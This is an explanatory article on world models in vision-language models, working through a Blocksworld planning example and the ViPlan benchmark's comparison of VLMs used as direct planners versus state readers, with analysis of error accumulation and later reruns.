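# World models inside vision-language models: planning several actions ahead and keeping track of the state

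## What a world model is and what planning from images requires

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers also test VLMs as planners by giving them a picture of a scene and a goal, then asking for a series of actions that would achieve the goal. This kind of planning seems to require a model of how actions change the scene, so that the planner can reject a bad action before anyone takes it. A VLM might have such a model, or it might rely on general knowledge, meaning what it has learned about how things usually go rather than what is true in the particular scene. A single good plan rarely shows which of the two produced it.

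### From a picture and a prompt to text

Most current VLMs have a vision encoder, a language model and a component that connects them. In the usual design, described in Vo's (2026) textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, the encoder cuts the image into small square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, then mixes information between the patches, so the vector for one corner of a block also reflects what is around it. The language model processes the resulting vectors, called visual tokens, alongside the vectors for the words of the prompt.

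In Qwen3-VL, an open family of models from Alibaba, the connecting piece is a small two-layer network. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it compresses each two-by-two group of the encoder's features into a single visual token. With 16-pixel patches, one token would cover 32 by 32 pixels, and a picture of 640 by 480 pixels would become 300 tokens. The developers first trained this network with the encoder and the language model frozen, then trained all the parts together. The language model had therefore already learned from text before it processed any images.

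Text comes out one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the visual tokens v and the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. In symbols, the probability of a whole text is

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v).

This loop has no separate list of objects and their positions. If the system keeps one at all, it is either in the activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its next token) or in text the model has already written. The text matters a good deal for planning because many VLMs write out their reasoning before the answer (chain of thought), which can carry facts about the scene from one step to the next.

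### States, actions and transitions

The state of a scene is the set of facts about it that matter for the task at one moment, such as which block is on which. It differs from an observation, which is whatever reaches the agent: a photograph, a sensor reading. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds three-dimensional scene models, stresses that an agent never gets the state directly, only observations of it. An action changes the state, and a transition function says how:

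s′ = T(s, a),

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the state that follows. Where chance plays a part, T gives probabilities for several possible next states instead of a single one. Feeding each result back in gives the outcome of a whole series of actions, so a good T lets an agent try out a plan without carrying it out.

A world model is anything that serves as T. World Labs traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. The term has since spread to video generators, physics engines and much else, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) sorts these uses into explicit and implicit world models. An explicit world model is a component that takes a state and an action and returns a predicted next state. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has one and searches over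 its predictions before choosing a move. An implicit world model consists of whatever regularities a network trained for another purpose has picked up in its weights and activations, with no separate component to query.

A VLM's world model can be explicit or implicit. Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, trained a model on videos to output actions interleaved with the changes each one causes, so predicting transitions is an explicit part of its training. An ordinary VLM isn't explicitly trained to do this. If it has a world model, the model is implicit, and researchers have to infer it from the VLM's answers or look for it in the activations.

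### A block problem, worked by hand

Blocksworld is a classic planning problem in which stacked blocks must be moved one at a time into a given arrangement. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of planning from images, includes a small case with four columns, C1 to C4. A purple block P starts in C1, a yellow block Y in C2 and a red block R in C4; C3 is empty. The goal is to have R in C1, Y in C3 and P in C4.

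Planning researchers write such a problem in a formal language, most often PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Its basic unit is the predicate, a yes-or-no fact about named objects, such as "P is in C1", "red is on blue" or "R is clear", meaning nothing is on top of R. A state is a list of the true predicates, and any predicate not listed counts as false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can be taken, and effects, which are the predicates it makes true or false.

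This version of Blocksworld has a single action, moving block b to column c. The preconditions are that b is clear and that b is not already in c. The effects take a little more care:

- b leaves its old column, and any block it was resting on becomes clear.
- b is now in column c, on top of whatever block was clear there.
- That block, if there was one, is no longer clear.

Four moves solve the problem. The table shows the state after each move and how many of the goal's six facts (three positions and three clear blocks) are true at that point.

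| Move | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | Goal facts true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | P | Y | empty | R | 3 |
| Y to C3 | P | empty | Y | R | 4 |
| P to C2 | empty | P | Y | R | 4 |
| R to C1 | R | P | Y | empty | 5 |
| P to C4 | R | empty | Y | P | 6 |

The plan moves P to C2, which is not its goal column, because moving it straight to C4 would put it on top of R. R must be clear before it can move to C1. The rules allow the direct move, since P is clear and not yet in C4, but P would then have to come off R again, which adds a move.

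Counting goal facts does not reveal the mistake. After Y has gone to C3, the detour and the shortcut both leave four facts true, because the shortcut gains "P is in C4" but loses "R is clear". The difference appears only one move later, when R can leave after the detour but not after the shortcut. No three-move solution exists. All three blocks must change column, so each would have to move directly to its goal column, and whichever of P and R moved first would cover the other.

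A symbolic planner is a conventional program that takes the predicates, the action rules, the starting state and the goal, and searches for a series of actions that connects them. For a problem this size the search is trivial, and the answer is certain to follow the rules. But the program needs the starting state in symbols, and planning from images supplies only pixels. Merler and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways to use a VLM. As a direct planner ("VLM-as-planner"), the model receives the image and chooses the actions itself. As a state reader ("VLM-as-grounder"), it only answers questions about the state, such as whether the red block is clear, while a symbolic planner chooses the actions.

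### Four jobs, and three kinds of state tracking

A direct planner has to do four jobs itself. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in nearly the same way for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets.

State reading means working out the current state from the image, for instance that P is in C1 and C3 is empty. Transition prediction means predicting what one action will change, for instance that moving P to C4 will cover R. State tracking means keeping the state correct over a series of actions, so that after moving Y to C3 and P to C2, the model still has R in C4 and C1 empty. Search means comparing possible series of actions to find one that reaches the goal, which here requires rejecting the shortcut.

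A model can do one job well and fail at the next. It could predict every single move correctly and still plan badly because it never compared the shorter route with the longer one. The number of arrangements to search also grows quickly with the number of blocks. In four columns, three blocks allow 120 arrangements, with nine legal moves from the starting one, and six blocks allow 60,480. A wrong plan by itself doesn't show which job went wrong, so Zhang and colleagues tested each job separately, using the same boards as the full puzzle.

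"State tracking" needs more care than the other terms, because researchers use it for three situations that differ a lot in difficulty. Cohen and Mooney (2025), in *MET-Bench*, define the task as computing a final state from a starting state and a series of actions:

S_T = f(S₀, a₁, a₂, …, a_T).

The formula fits all three situations, and it leaves out what the model gets to see along the way.

Sometimes the state stays visible, as when a camera takes a new picture after a robot moves a block. The model can then track the state by reading it from each new picture, and an earlier error need not carry over.

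In other tasks, the actions really happen but the state is hidden. Cohen and Mooney's example is the shell game: a ball lies under one of three cups, someone swaps the cups in pairs, and the model must say where the ball ended up. The model receives each swap as text or as an image, but no image shows the ball, so it must track the ball from memory rather than by sight.

While a model is planning, no block has moved yet, and every state after the present one is the model's own prediction. In the tracking test of Zhang and colleagues, for example, the model receives one board and a list of 5, 10, 15 or 20 moves and must report the player's position after each move. An error at move three carries into every later position, and the model gets no new image to correct it.

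A new image after every move lets a planner see that block R is buried, but choosing a good move still requires predicting a step or two ahead. Failing to do so wastes a move in Blocksworld, but in Sokoban a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

### The argument that VLMs hold implicit world models

Those who think a network trained to continue text holds something like T argue from its training data. Text about events follows the order of events, so a sentence about a glass sliding off a table makes a sentence about broken glass more likely. Training a network to predict such continuations well, across an enormous body of text, pushes it to learn the regularities that produced them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called text "a projection of the world", in remarks quoted in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Oh extends the argument to VLMs, whose training on images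 and video should add knowledge of spatial layout and physical interaction. In Oh's example, a VLM was given a still photograph of a diver in mid-air and asked what would happen in the next second. It described the diver finishing the rotation, stretching out and entering the water hands first.

A more formal version starts from the training objective. If the data are records of interaction in which states and actions alternate (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on), predicting what follows an action is transition prediction, and predicting what follows a state is choosing an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that one predictive objective can therefore teach both. *From Word to World* (2025) tested language models in text-based environments and found that those trained on enough of these records kept a coherent state over long interactions, but only where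 the training had covered the relevant behaviours. This suggests that this type of network can learn an implicit world model, but the models tested had special training in how an environment responds, so the result does not show that a general-purpose VLM has one.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be recovered by studying the agent's choices. The recovered model gets more accurate as the agent gets better or its goals more complex. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that choose partly at random, though the model recovered from the latter is less accurate. The theorem does not establish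 that VLMs have world models, although it is sometimes read that way, because it covers only agents that perform well enough. A VLM that buries R whenever the shortcut looks attractive does not meet that condition, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The main objection to calling VLMs implicit world models is that their training objective contains no explicit notion of action, which Oh concedes while defending the term. A VLM learns which things tend to occur together, but a planner needs to know what would happen if it acted. Knowing what usually happens is enough to predict that a diver will reach the water, since divers nearly always do. It is not enough to predict what happens when block P moves to C4, because that depends on whether R is there now, and no amount of experience with typical block scenes can supply that information. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher, goes further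 and attributes much of the success of language models to "approximate retrieval" from memorised data. In *A Step Toward World Models*, a survey of robotics, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) include VLMs within the scope of world modelling but say that relying on them alone often limits prediction over long horizons.

### What "has a world model" can mean

Some of this dispute is about what "world model" means. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the term can be interpreted in several ways, and at least three of these interpretations require different evidence.

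On the weakest reading, a VLM has a world model if it correctly answers questions about the next state. For example, we can show it the four columns, ask whether R would still be clear after P moved to C4, and check the answer. Such tests are easy to run, and for someone who only wants a working planner, correct answers over a wide enough range may be all that matters. But a system can answer correctly without having anything we would call a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. Quanta Magazine describes a less contrived case, a language model that gave nearly perfect driving directions between points in Manhattan. Its performance collapsed when researchers blocked a random 1% of the streets, which would be surprising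 if it had a consistent street map to consult.

A stronger reading requires that the activations encode the state. Researchers test for this with a probe, a simple function, usually linear, that they train to read a fact such as "R is clear" off the network's activations. Li and colleagues add two conditions to rule out trivial successes. An equally simple function must not be able to read the fact off the input, and the fact must not be a simple readout of the output the network is meant to produce. The first condition matters when the prompt describes the blocks in words, because the state is then already in the input. Their definition covers only the representation of a state and leaves the effects of actions to later work. An informative probe for planning would therefore look for a state that no picture has shown, such as the arrangement two moves ahead.

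The most demanding reading is that the network uses the encoded state to choose its actions. A probe alone cannot show this, because activations can encode information that does not affect the output. Researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to continue product reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. Fixing that neuron at one value made the network write positive text, and fixing it at another made it write negative text. The equivalent test in Blocksworld would be to overwrite the activations so that they encode R as buried, and see whether the model stops proposing to move R.

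A single VLM can have a world model in one sense and lack one in another. It might correctly answer that moving P to C4 would cover R, yet propose that move when used as a direct planner. Mixtures are also likely. Li and colleagues allow that a network may combine a partial world model with rough heuristics, and they suspect that the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system is a local world model, which works for some kinds of input but not others. If so, finding a state encoding for pictures of coloured blocks would not show that the same network has one for a kitchen.

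## The same models tested as planners and as state readers

A VLM that answers questions about a scene correctly may still choose bad actions in it, so it is useful to test the same model at both jobs on the same tasks. ViPlan, the benchmark behind the three-block problem above, does this. As Merler and colleagues point out, the symbolic system in an earlier comparison, DKPROMPT, could make a new plan whenever something went wrong, while the direct planner had to commit to a whole plan at the start. That difference alone might have caused any gap between the two. In ViPlan both methods run in the same closed loop, meaning that the model gets a new picture after every action and can act on it. The benchmark has changed since its first release in 2025, and papers that cite older versions give different numbers.

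### Two domains with opposite difficulties

The Blocksworld half of ViPlan uses photorealistic rendered images of coloured blocks in labelled columns. The household half runs in iGibson 2.0, a simulator of furnished homes, where a robot sorts books, packs food or clears out drawers. The robot has seven actions: go to an object, grasp it, place it on, next to or inside something, and open or close a container.

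Each half has three splits of 25 tasks. The table gives the length of the plans the tasks require.

| Split | Blocks | Columns | Moves, Blocksworld | Actions, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 4 | 3–5 | 4–6 |
| Medium | 5 | 5 | 5–10 | 8–10 |
| Hard | 6 | 4 | 8–15 | 11–15 |

The hard Blocksworld split has one more block than the medium split and one column fewer, so it also buries more blocks.

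In the household tasks, the simulator skips the robot's motor control and moves objects directly to a position that counts as the action's outcome, chosen at random from the allowed ones. Actions occasionally fail, and the model has to detect this. Merler and colleagues ran a symbolic planner with the full simulator state to check that every task was solvable.

A picture of the blocks shows everything relevant to the task, but the robot's camera shows only part of a home. ViPlan therefore supplies facts from the simulator about objects out of view, which it calls privileged information. The direct planner gets these facts as sentences in its prompt, while for the state reader, the program enters them into the state.

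Both prompts for the direct planner also state the rules. The Blocksworld prompt gives the rules of the worked example above. The household prompt lists the preconditions and effects of all seven actions and includes a hint that an unreachable object may be inside a closed container. A direct planner therefore only has to apply the given rules to the scene in the picture. This is easier than holding a transition function T in its weights, which makes the failures in Blocksworld more striking.

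### One step of each method

For the three-block problem, with P in C1, Y in C2 and R in C4, the direct planner receives the picture, the goal in words, the rules, and a list of the actions taken so far with a note on which ones failed. It has to answer in JSON, a strict text format that software can read. In the Plan variant, the model writes out a whole plan, perhaps Y to C3, P to C2, R to C1, P to C4. The software carries out only the first move, takes a new picture and prompts the model for a complete plan again. In the Action variant, the model gives only the next move. Each variant also has a version in which the model writes a chain of thought first, which makes four versions in total. If the model proposes an illegal move, the software leaves the blocks where they are and adds the failure to the list.

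When a VLM is tested as a state reader, the program turns each possible predicate into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the yellow block is the topmost of its column, and asks the VLM each one separately. Three blocks and four columns give 45 questions if the program skips pointless ones, such as whether a block is on itself. The answers make up the starting state, and Fast Downward, a widely used symbolic planner, finds a plan from it, so the VLM never names an action.

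Suppose the plan starts with Y to C3. Before the move, the program asks the VLM whether yellow is topmost (the answer should be yes) and whether yellow is already in C3 (the answer should be no). After the move, it checks the effects by giving the VLM the new picture and asking whether yellow is now in C3 and whether it has left C2. If an answer differs from what the rules predict, the program rebuilds its state by asking the full set of questions again about the current picture, then makes a new plan from the answers. In the household, it asks only about things the camera can see.

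The state reader also has four variants: plain, with a chain of thought before each answer, with a memory, and with both. The memory adds the VLM's earlier answers to the next round of questions, with a warning that one of them may have been wrong, after a move fails or the VLM judges a precondition unmet.

So the state reader does only one of the four tasks, while the direct planner does all four and gets a new picture after each move to help with tracking.

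### The choice of models

Merler and colleagues ran 21 open models on all 150 tasks, each as a plain Plan planner and as a plain state reader, and kept the five with the best average scores: InternVL3.5 38B, InternVL3 78B, Qwen3-VL 32B, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Gemma-3 27B, all from 2025. (38B means 38 billion parameters.) Only these five ran all eight variants. Three OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025), served as reference points and were not part of the selection. Every model ran at temperature zero, which makes it pick its most probable token each time, so the same prompt should give the same answer.

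### Each method wins one domain

Averaged over the five open models and all variants, state readers solved 46% of the Blocksworld tasks and direct planners solved 9%. In the household domain, state readers solved 5% and direct planners 34%. Across both domains the averages are 25% and 22%, so a single overall score would hide that the better approach differed by domain.

The table gives success rates in percent for the simple, medium and hard splits. The rows for single models show the Plan planner and the state reader, both without chain of thought.

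| Model | Role | Blocksworld | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, all variants | planner | 22 / 6 / 1 | 58 / 27 / 18 |
| | reader | 67 / 47 / 24 | 11 / 1 / 3 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | planner | 40 / 8 / 0 | 44 / 8 / 20 |
| | reader | 100 / 88 / 60 | 8 / 4 / 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | planner | 24 / 4 / 4 | 88 / 52 / 36 |
| | reader | 100 / 76 / 48 | 16 / 0 / 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | planner | 32 / 8 / 0 | 76 / 72 / 16 |
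| | reader | 96 / 76 / 36 | 16 / 0 / 0 |

The open models' scores vary widely around the averages. InternVL3.5 38B solved every simple Blocksworld task as a state reader and beat GPT-5.2 on the other two splits, while Gemma-3 27B solved 20% of the simple tasks and none of the rest. The direction of the gap between planning and state reading is much more consistent across models, and it reverses between the domains for both OpenAI models as it does for the open ones.

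Merler and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences between the domains. In Blocksworld the picture is clear, exact positions matter, and knowing how stacks of blocks usually look doesn't help. Household tasks follow a familiar order, such as opening the drawer before taking out the bowl, so a model can do much of the planning from general knowledge. One of the open models solved household tasks just as often on average when the developers replaced the picture with a blank one, which fits this account. The state readers had trouble with looser household predicates, such as whether an object is within reach, and a single wrong answer can make a whole task fail.

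### Written reasoning helps some planners a lot

Merler and colleagues conclude that chain of thought brings no consistent benefit, and this holds for the open models on average. Asking for written reasoning raised the Plan variant's score from 7% to 10% in Blocksworld but lowered it from 39% to 23% in the household domain. The Action variant rose from 7% to 14% in Blocksworld and fell from 41% to 35% in the household domain. State readers hardly changed in either domain.

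Part of the drop in household scores came from the limit on answer length. The developers capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, and Qwen3-VL 32B sometimes hit the cap before it had named an action. Raising the limit to 4,096 increased its household score as a Plan planner with written reasoning from 20% to 35%. The five-model average rose only to 26%, well below the 39% without reasoning. The developers suggest that the models lose track of the task when the prompt is long and the plan needs many steps.

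The averages also mix models that react in opposite ways. In Blocksworld, written reasoning raised Qwen3-VL 32B's scores as a Plan planner from 4/0/0% to 48/20/4% and lowered InternVL3.5 38B's from 40/8/0% to 12/0/0%. When Merler and colleagues tested the effect statistically, they averaged over all the models from the selection stage, most of which could not plan in Blocksworld at all. On the medium split, only three of the 21 open models solved anything without written reasoning, and three did with it. With so many zeros in both conditions, the average is a poor measure of how written reasoning affects the models that can use the extra text.

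GPT-4.1 gained the most from being asked to write out its reasoning. As a direct planner in Blocksworld it rose from 24/4/4% to 84/48/12%, or from 6 to 21 of 25 tasks on the simple split and from 1 to 12 on the medium one. The same request lowered its household scores from 88/52/36% to 60/44/32%. ViPlan tested GPT-5.2 only without the request, so the 32/8/0% in the table is probably a poor guide to what GPT-5.2 could have done as a planner. Without written reasoning, GPT-4.1 had scored even lower on the simple and medium splits.

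### How direct planners get stuck

Merler and colleagues examined failed attempts and found that one refused move is often followed by only refused moves until the attempt ends. Sometimes the planner alternates between two illegal moves. In one Blocksworld case, the model kept trying to move the green block to column C5, where it already was, and the yellow block to C3, although yellow was not free to move. In its written explanation, green moved to C5 after yellow and blue had moved, as if green were somewhere else. In other cases, including one in the household, the planner repeats a single illegal action. The researchers attribute both patterns to the model misdiagnosing why the first move failed.

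The software's setup makes such loops more likely. A refused move leaves the blocks where they were, so the next picture is the same and the next prompt only adds a line to the list of failures. At temperature zero, a model that doesn't use that line will give the same answer again.

Written reasoning can also produce a loop. In one Blocksworld attempt, the model began with a sensible description, which stated that purple was already on top of red, as the goal required. It then wrote a paragraph that listed the blocks one by one and treated "red under purple" as still to be done. It repeated that paragraph word for word 24 more times and ran out of tokens without naming a move.

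Some failures are unrelated to planning. A step is lost when the model's answer isn't valid JSON, because the software can't read it. This happened about equally often in both domains, mostly with Qwen3-VL 32B and InternVL3.5 38B. It adds a little noise to every planner score but can't explain the difference between Blocksworld and the household domain.

### Memory, reading or look-ahead

Direct planners fail 91% of Blocksworld tasks, and forgetting is the least likely cause. The current state is visible at every step, and the prompt lists every earlier move and whether it worked. A planner that kept none of its earlier reasoning would still have all the information it needs to choose the next move.

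A failure to see the blocks is a better candidate, but the state readers' results are evidence against the simplest version of that explanation. InternVL3.5 38B solved only 8% of medium tasks as a planner, but as a reader it answered questions about the pictures well enough to solve 88%, so the same network can recover the positions of the blocks from the image. However, the reader is given the fact to check, in questions such as "is yellow the topmost of its column?", while the planner has to work out that it should check this before moving yellow.

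Both preconditions of a Blocksworld move concern the current state, so checking them requires no prediction. Illegal moves, such as trying to move a buried block, therefore suggest that the models fail to apply the rules in their prompt to the picture they are given. Still, some illegal moves may begin as planning errors. A model may work out that yellow must go to C3 at some point, but name that move before clearing whatever is on top of yellow. In that case, it has put the moves in the wrong order rather than misread the picture.

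The fall in success from 22% to 6% to 1% as plans got longer does not by itself show that planners cope with short horizons and break down on long ones. A planner that errs equally often at every move would produce nearly the same fall if one bad move were enough to make the attempt fail, which is roughly how the loops behave. With a 69% chance of getting each move right, and plans of 4, 7.5 and 11.5 moves (the middle of each range), the predicted success rates are 23%, 6% and 1%. In the household, an 88% chance per action predicts 54%, 32% and 19%, and the planners scored 58%, 27% and 18%. These scores are averages over different models, so the close fit is partly luck.

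GPT-4.1 with written reasoning, by contrast, makes worse individual moves as the problems grow. By the same arithmetic, its scores of 84%, 48% and 12% on the simple, medium and hard splits come to about 96%, 91% and 83% per move. A limit on look-ahead would have that effect, and so would trouble reading crowded pictures. GPT-4.1 did read them less well, as its score as a state reader fell from 100% to 48% over the same splits.

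Asking GPT-4.1 to reason in writing did not improve its state reading (100/76/48% without, 92/76/44% with), but it more than tripled the model's planning score on the simple split. The text let the model record where the blocks were and work through moves before choosing one. ViPlan can't separate those two uses because it records only whether the task was solved. The results are evidence about implicit world models in one specific respect: without written text, these models seldom turned a state they could read and rules they had been given into a legal and useful next move.

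### Limits, and two reruns that change the ranking

Merler and colleagues ran each experiment once. With 25 tasks in a split, the standard error of a success rate can reach 10 percentage points, and the household simulator adds more variation by choosing positions at random. They warn against ranking variants of the same method on small differences. Most of the gaps between planners and readers are far larger.

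The five models were chosen using the same tasks that later produced the results, so the scores are probably a little optimistic, as the developers acknowledge. The selection may also have favoured state reading. InternVL3.5 38B ranked first mainly because it averaged 83% as a state reader in Blocksworld. Its other three averages were 16%, 24% and 4%. Selecting models this way tends to pick good Blocksworld readers, which would raise the 46%. The OpenAI models were not selected by score and show the same gap, so the selection can't have created it.

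A bigger worry is that the household result may depend on the text about hidden objects. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, removed that text and ran the household tasks with GPT-4.1. The direct planner solved 20%, 7% and 33% of the tasks in the three splits, and the state reader solved 40%, 21% and 0%. In ViPlan, the same model had scored 88%, 52% and 36% as a planner and 16%, 0% and 0% as a reader. Without the text, the planner lost its lead on the shorter tasks. It assumed that a bowl in a closed cabinet was within reach and tried to grasp it.

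The two experiments do not match exactly, though. The state reader did better with less information, so something else in the set-up must have changed. The samples also look small. The percentages fit 15, 14 and 9 tasks, which would make the planner's 33% on the hard split three tasks out of nine. Even so, the planner's drop from 88% to 20% on simple tasks shows that, in ViPlan's household tasks, it had been planning largely from text describing where things were, rather than from images.

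ViPlan also includes no model newer than GPT-5.2. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) reran both of ViPlan's methods with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a cheap Google model, and the ranking of the two methods reversed in both domains. The table compares the two reruns, again by success rate (%) on the simple, medium and hard splits.

| Rerun | Domain | Direct planner | State reader |
|---|---|---|---|
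| Azirar and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Blocksworld | 96 / 92 / 44 | 80 / 20 / 0 |
| Azirar and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Household | 8 / 0 / 0 | 44 / 48 / 0 |
| Azran and colleagues, GPT-4.1, no text on hidden objects | Household | 20 / 7 / 33 | 40 / 21 / 0 |

Azirar and colleagues attribute their lower scores to their use of a budget model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model did better as a Blocksworld planner than any model in ViPlan. It also read pictures well enough that their own system, in which it wrote out the whole state in one structured answer, solved 100%, 100% and 76% of the Blocksworld tasks. Its poor results as a state reader seem to come from having to answer a long series of separate yes-or-no questions. It is unclear why it did so badly as a household planner, when much larger models from 2025 did well.

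In the Blocksworld rerun, a direct planner solved 92% of problems needing five to ten moves, so it can usually read the blocks, follow the rules and order its moves well enough to reach the goal. The 9% average for direct planners covers only five open models from 2025, so it doesn't show that VLMs in general can't plan from a picture. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still failed more than half of the problems in the hard split.

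## Reading the current state from an image

Even a planner that predicts the effect of every move correctly will fail if it starts from the wrong arrangement of blocks. ViPlan is useful for studying how well models read the state from an image, because its state reader has to give the whole state as separate yes-or-no answers, and Merler and colleagues checked each answer against the true state. A direct planner uses the same picture but doesn't write out the state in a form that can be checked this way.

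For the six blocks and four columns of a hard Blocksworld problem, one full reading of the picture takes 84 answers, not counting pointless questions:

- 6 on whether a block is clear ("Is the red block the topmost of its column?")
- 24 on whether a block is in a given column
- 30 on whether one block is directly on another
- 24 on which columns are to the left or right of which

The program asks more questions before and after each move, and a single task can require up to 120 correct answers.

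### How small errors add up

Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent of one another. The chance that it answers n questions without a mistake is then pⁿ. For 120 questions, this gives:

| Accuracy per question | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|
| 98% | 9% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 89% |

Because each task here needs many correct answers, a model that gets 98% of answers right would fail nine tasks in ten, while one that gets 99.9% right would solve nearly nine in ten. On an ordinary test of separate questions, both would look close to perfect. Merler and colleagues plotted success against the number of answers a task needs, and for most models that did well on a single answer, success dropped quickly as the number grew.

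The formula underestimates how often the better state readers in ViPlan complete long tasks. They score 97 to 99% per question on the larger problems, so the formula predicts that they should fail most of these tasks. However, InternVL3.5 38B averaged 98% on the hard split and solved 60% of the tasks. Rounding can't explain the difference, since even 98.5% accuracy over 120 questions would give a success rate of only 16%. To reach 60%, the model would need either 99.6% accuracy or tasks in which only about 25 of the answers mattered.

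The rule for moving a block never uses the order of the columns, so the answers to 24 of the 84 questions have no effect on the plan. A wrong answer about a block that the plan leaves alone is usually harmless too.

Errors also cluster. One confusing picture may cause several wrong answers without affecting other tasks, and at temperature zero, repeating the same question about the same picture should add no new risk. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of 544 simple questions, with and without pictures, in groups of four close variants. They asked a model each question six times and estimated how often it would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

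Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time on a single try. If all 16 tries were independent, it would get every one right 49% of the time, but it actually did so 80.5% of the time. Most of the difference comes from repeated tries at the same question, which tend to succeed or fail together. Errors on different variants were close to independent, since multiplying the four variants' scores gives 77.4%, near the actual 80.5%.

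When ViPlan's program rebuilds its state after a mismatch, the new reading can correct an earlier mistake. In a side experiment on an earlier version of the benchmark, Merler and colleagues made 10% of moves fail at random, which should trigger more of these readings. InternVL3 78B then solved 76% of the hard tasks, compared with 56% when no moves failed. The extra readings may have helped, but the difference is only five tasks out of 25.

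The formula is too optimistic because it uses a fixed accuracy, and accuracy tends to fall as the picture fills up. The smaller InternVL3.5 8B answered 93% of the "clear" questions correctly with three blocks and 81% with six. Longer tasks therefore need more answers, and each is harder to get right.

### Which facts are hard

On the hard split, several models have the same average accuracy but very different success rates. The table shows the results for three of them when they answer without written reasoning. All figures are percentages.

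| Model | Clear | On | In column | Column order | All questions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 100 | 95 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 98 | 97 | 100 | 98 | 36 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 81 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 8 |

At these accuracies, each model makes about 1.7 mistakes in a full reading of 84 questions, but the models differ in which questions they get wrong. Only six of the questions ask whether a block is clear, so getting a fifth of them wrong lowers a model's average accuracy by little more than one percentage point. But a block must be clear before it can move, so those six answers determine which moves the planner will consider.

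Average accuracy can fall while the success rate rises. When Merler and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL 8B to write out its reasoning before each answer, its accuracy on the hard split fell from 98% to 96%, but its success rate rose from 4% to 40%.

Merler and colleagues found "clear" the hardest Blocksworld predicate for most models, which they attribute to its being derived from other facts. "Red is on blue" concerns two blocks, but to judge whether red is clear, meaning topmost in its column, a model has to find the column and every block in it, then check that none is above red.

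A program could therefore work out "clear" from the "on" answers instead of asking the model. This would probably help InternVL3.5 8B, because five "on" answers at 98% accuracy are all correct about 90% of the time, versus 81% when the model is asked about "clear" directly. It would hurt InternVL3.5 38B, because five answers at 95% are all correct only 77% of the time, and the model makes almost no mistakes when asked directly. Derived facts such as "clear" are therefore not harder than "on" for every model.

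The scores for "on" also overstate how well the models read the image. Six blocks have 30 possible "on" facts, of which at most five can be true at once, so a model that always answered "no" would score at least 83%. Some weak models come close to doing this. DeepSeek-VL2 tends to answer "no" to everything, and it scored 93% for "on" and 23% for "clear" on the simple split.

Some of the measured error may come from inconsistent labels. Azirar and colleagues tested state reading on ProDG, a benchmark with photographs of physical scenes, and noticed that its annotators had labelled "clear" differently from one problem to the next. Their models read photographs of real blocks well, so success with this predicate structure isn't limited to computer-rendered pictures. The models had the most trouble with kitchen scenes.

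In ViPlan's household tasks, even the strongest models are less than 90% accurate at judging whether an object is within reach, whether it is next to another object and whether a container is open. They do better on "holding" and "inside", which have clearer meanings. The simulator's own rules set how close two objects must be to count as "next to" each other, and the picture doesn't show those rules. The camera angle adds to the difficulty, because a drawer seen from the front may look the same whether it is shut or slightly open. The program still queries the model about objects that are hard to see in the image.

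Overall accuracy in the household is therefore far lower than in Blocksworld. GPT-5.2 answered 82% of the questions on the hard split correctly but solved none of the tasks. At that rate, even 20 independent answers would all be correct only 2% of the time. InternVL3.5 38B, which read Blocksworld images most accurately, got 46% right, which is worse than guessing. Its score may partly reflect tasks in which it got stuck and repeated the same wrong answer many times.

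### Two ways to lose a task

A symbolic planner takes its starting state as given, so it cannot treat a doubtful fact with caution. *SkillWrapper* (2025), a study of robots that learn their own predicates, found the same mismatch outside simulation. The VLM classified facts much more accurately than the robots' planning success would suggest. In one experiment with a Franka robot arm, the state consisted of only 11 facts. A single wrong fact can be enough to make planning fail.

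In ViPlan, the harm from a VLM's error depends on whether it wrongly judges a precondition to be true or false. In one Blocksworld task, the plan called for moving the orange block to C2. The block was at the top of its column, as the move requires, but the VLM answered that it wasn't, so the program called off the move and looked for another plan. It found none, and the task ended.

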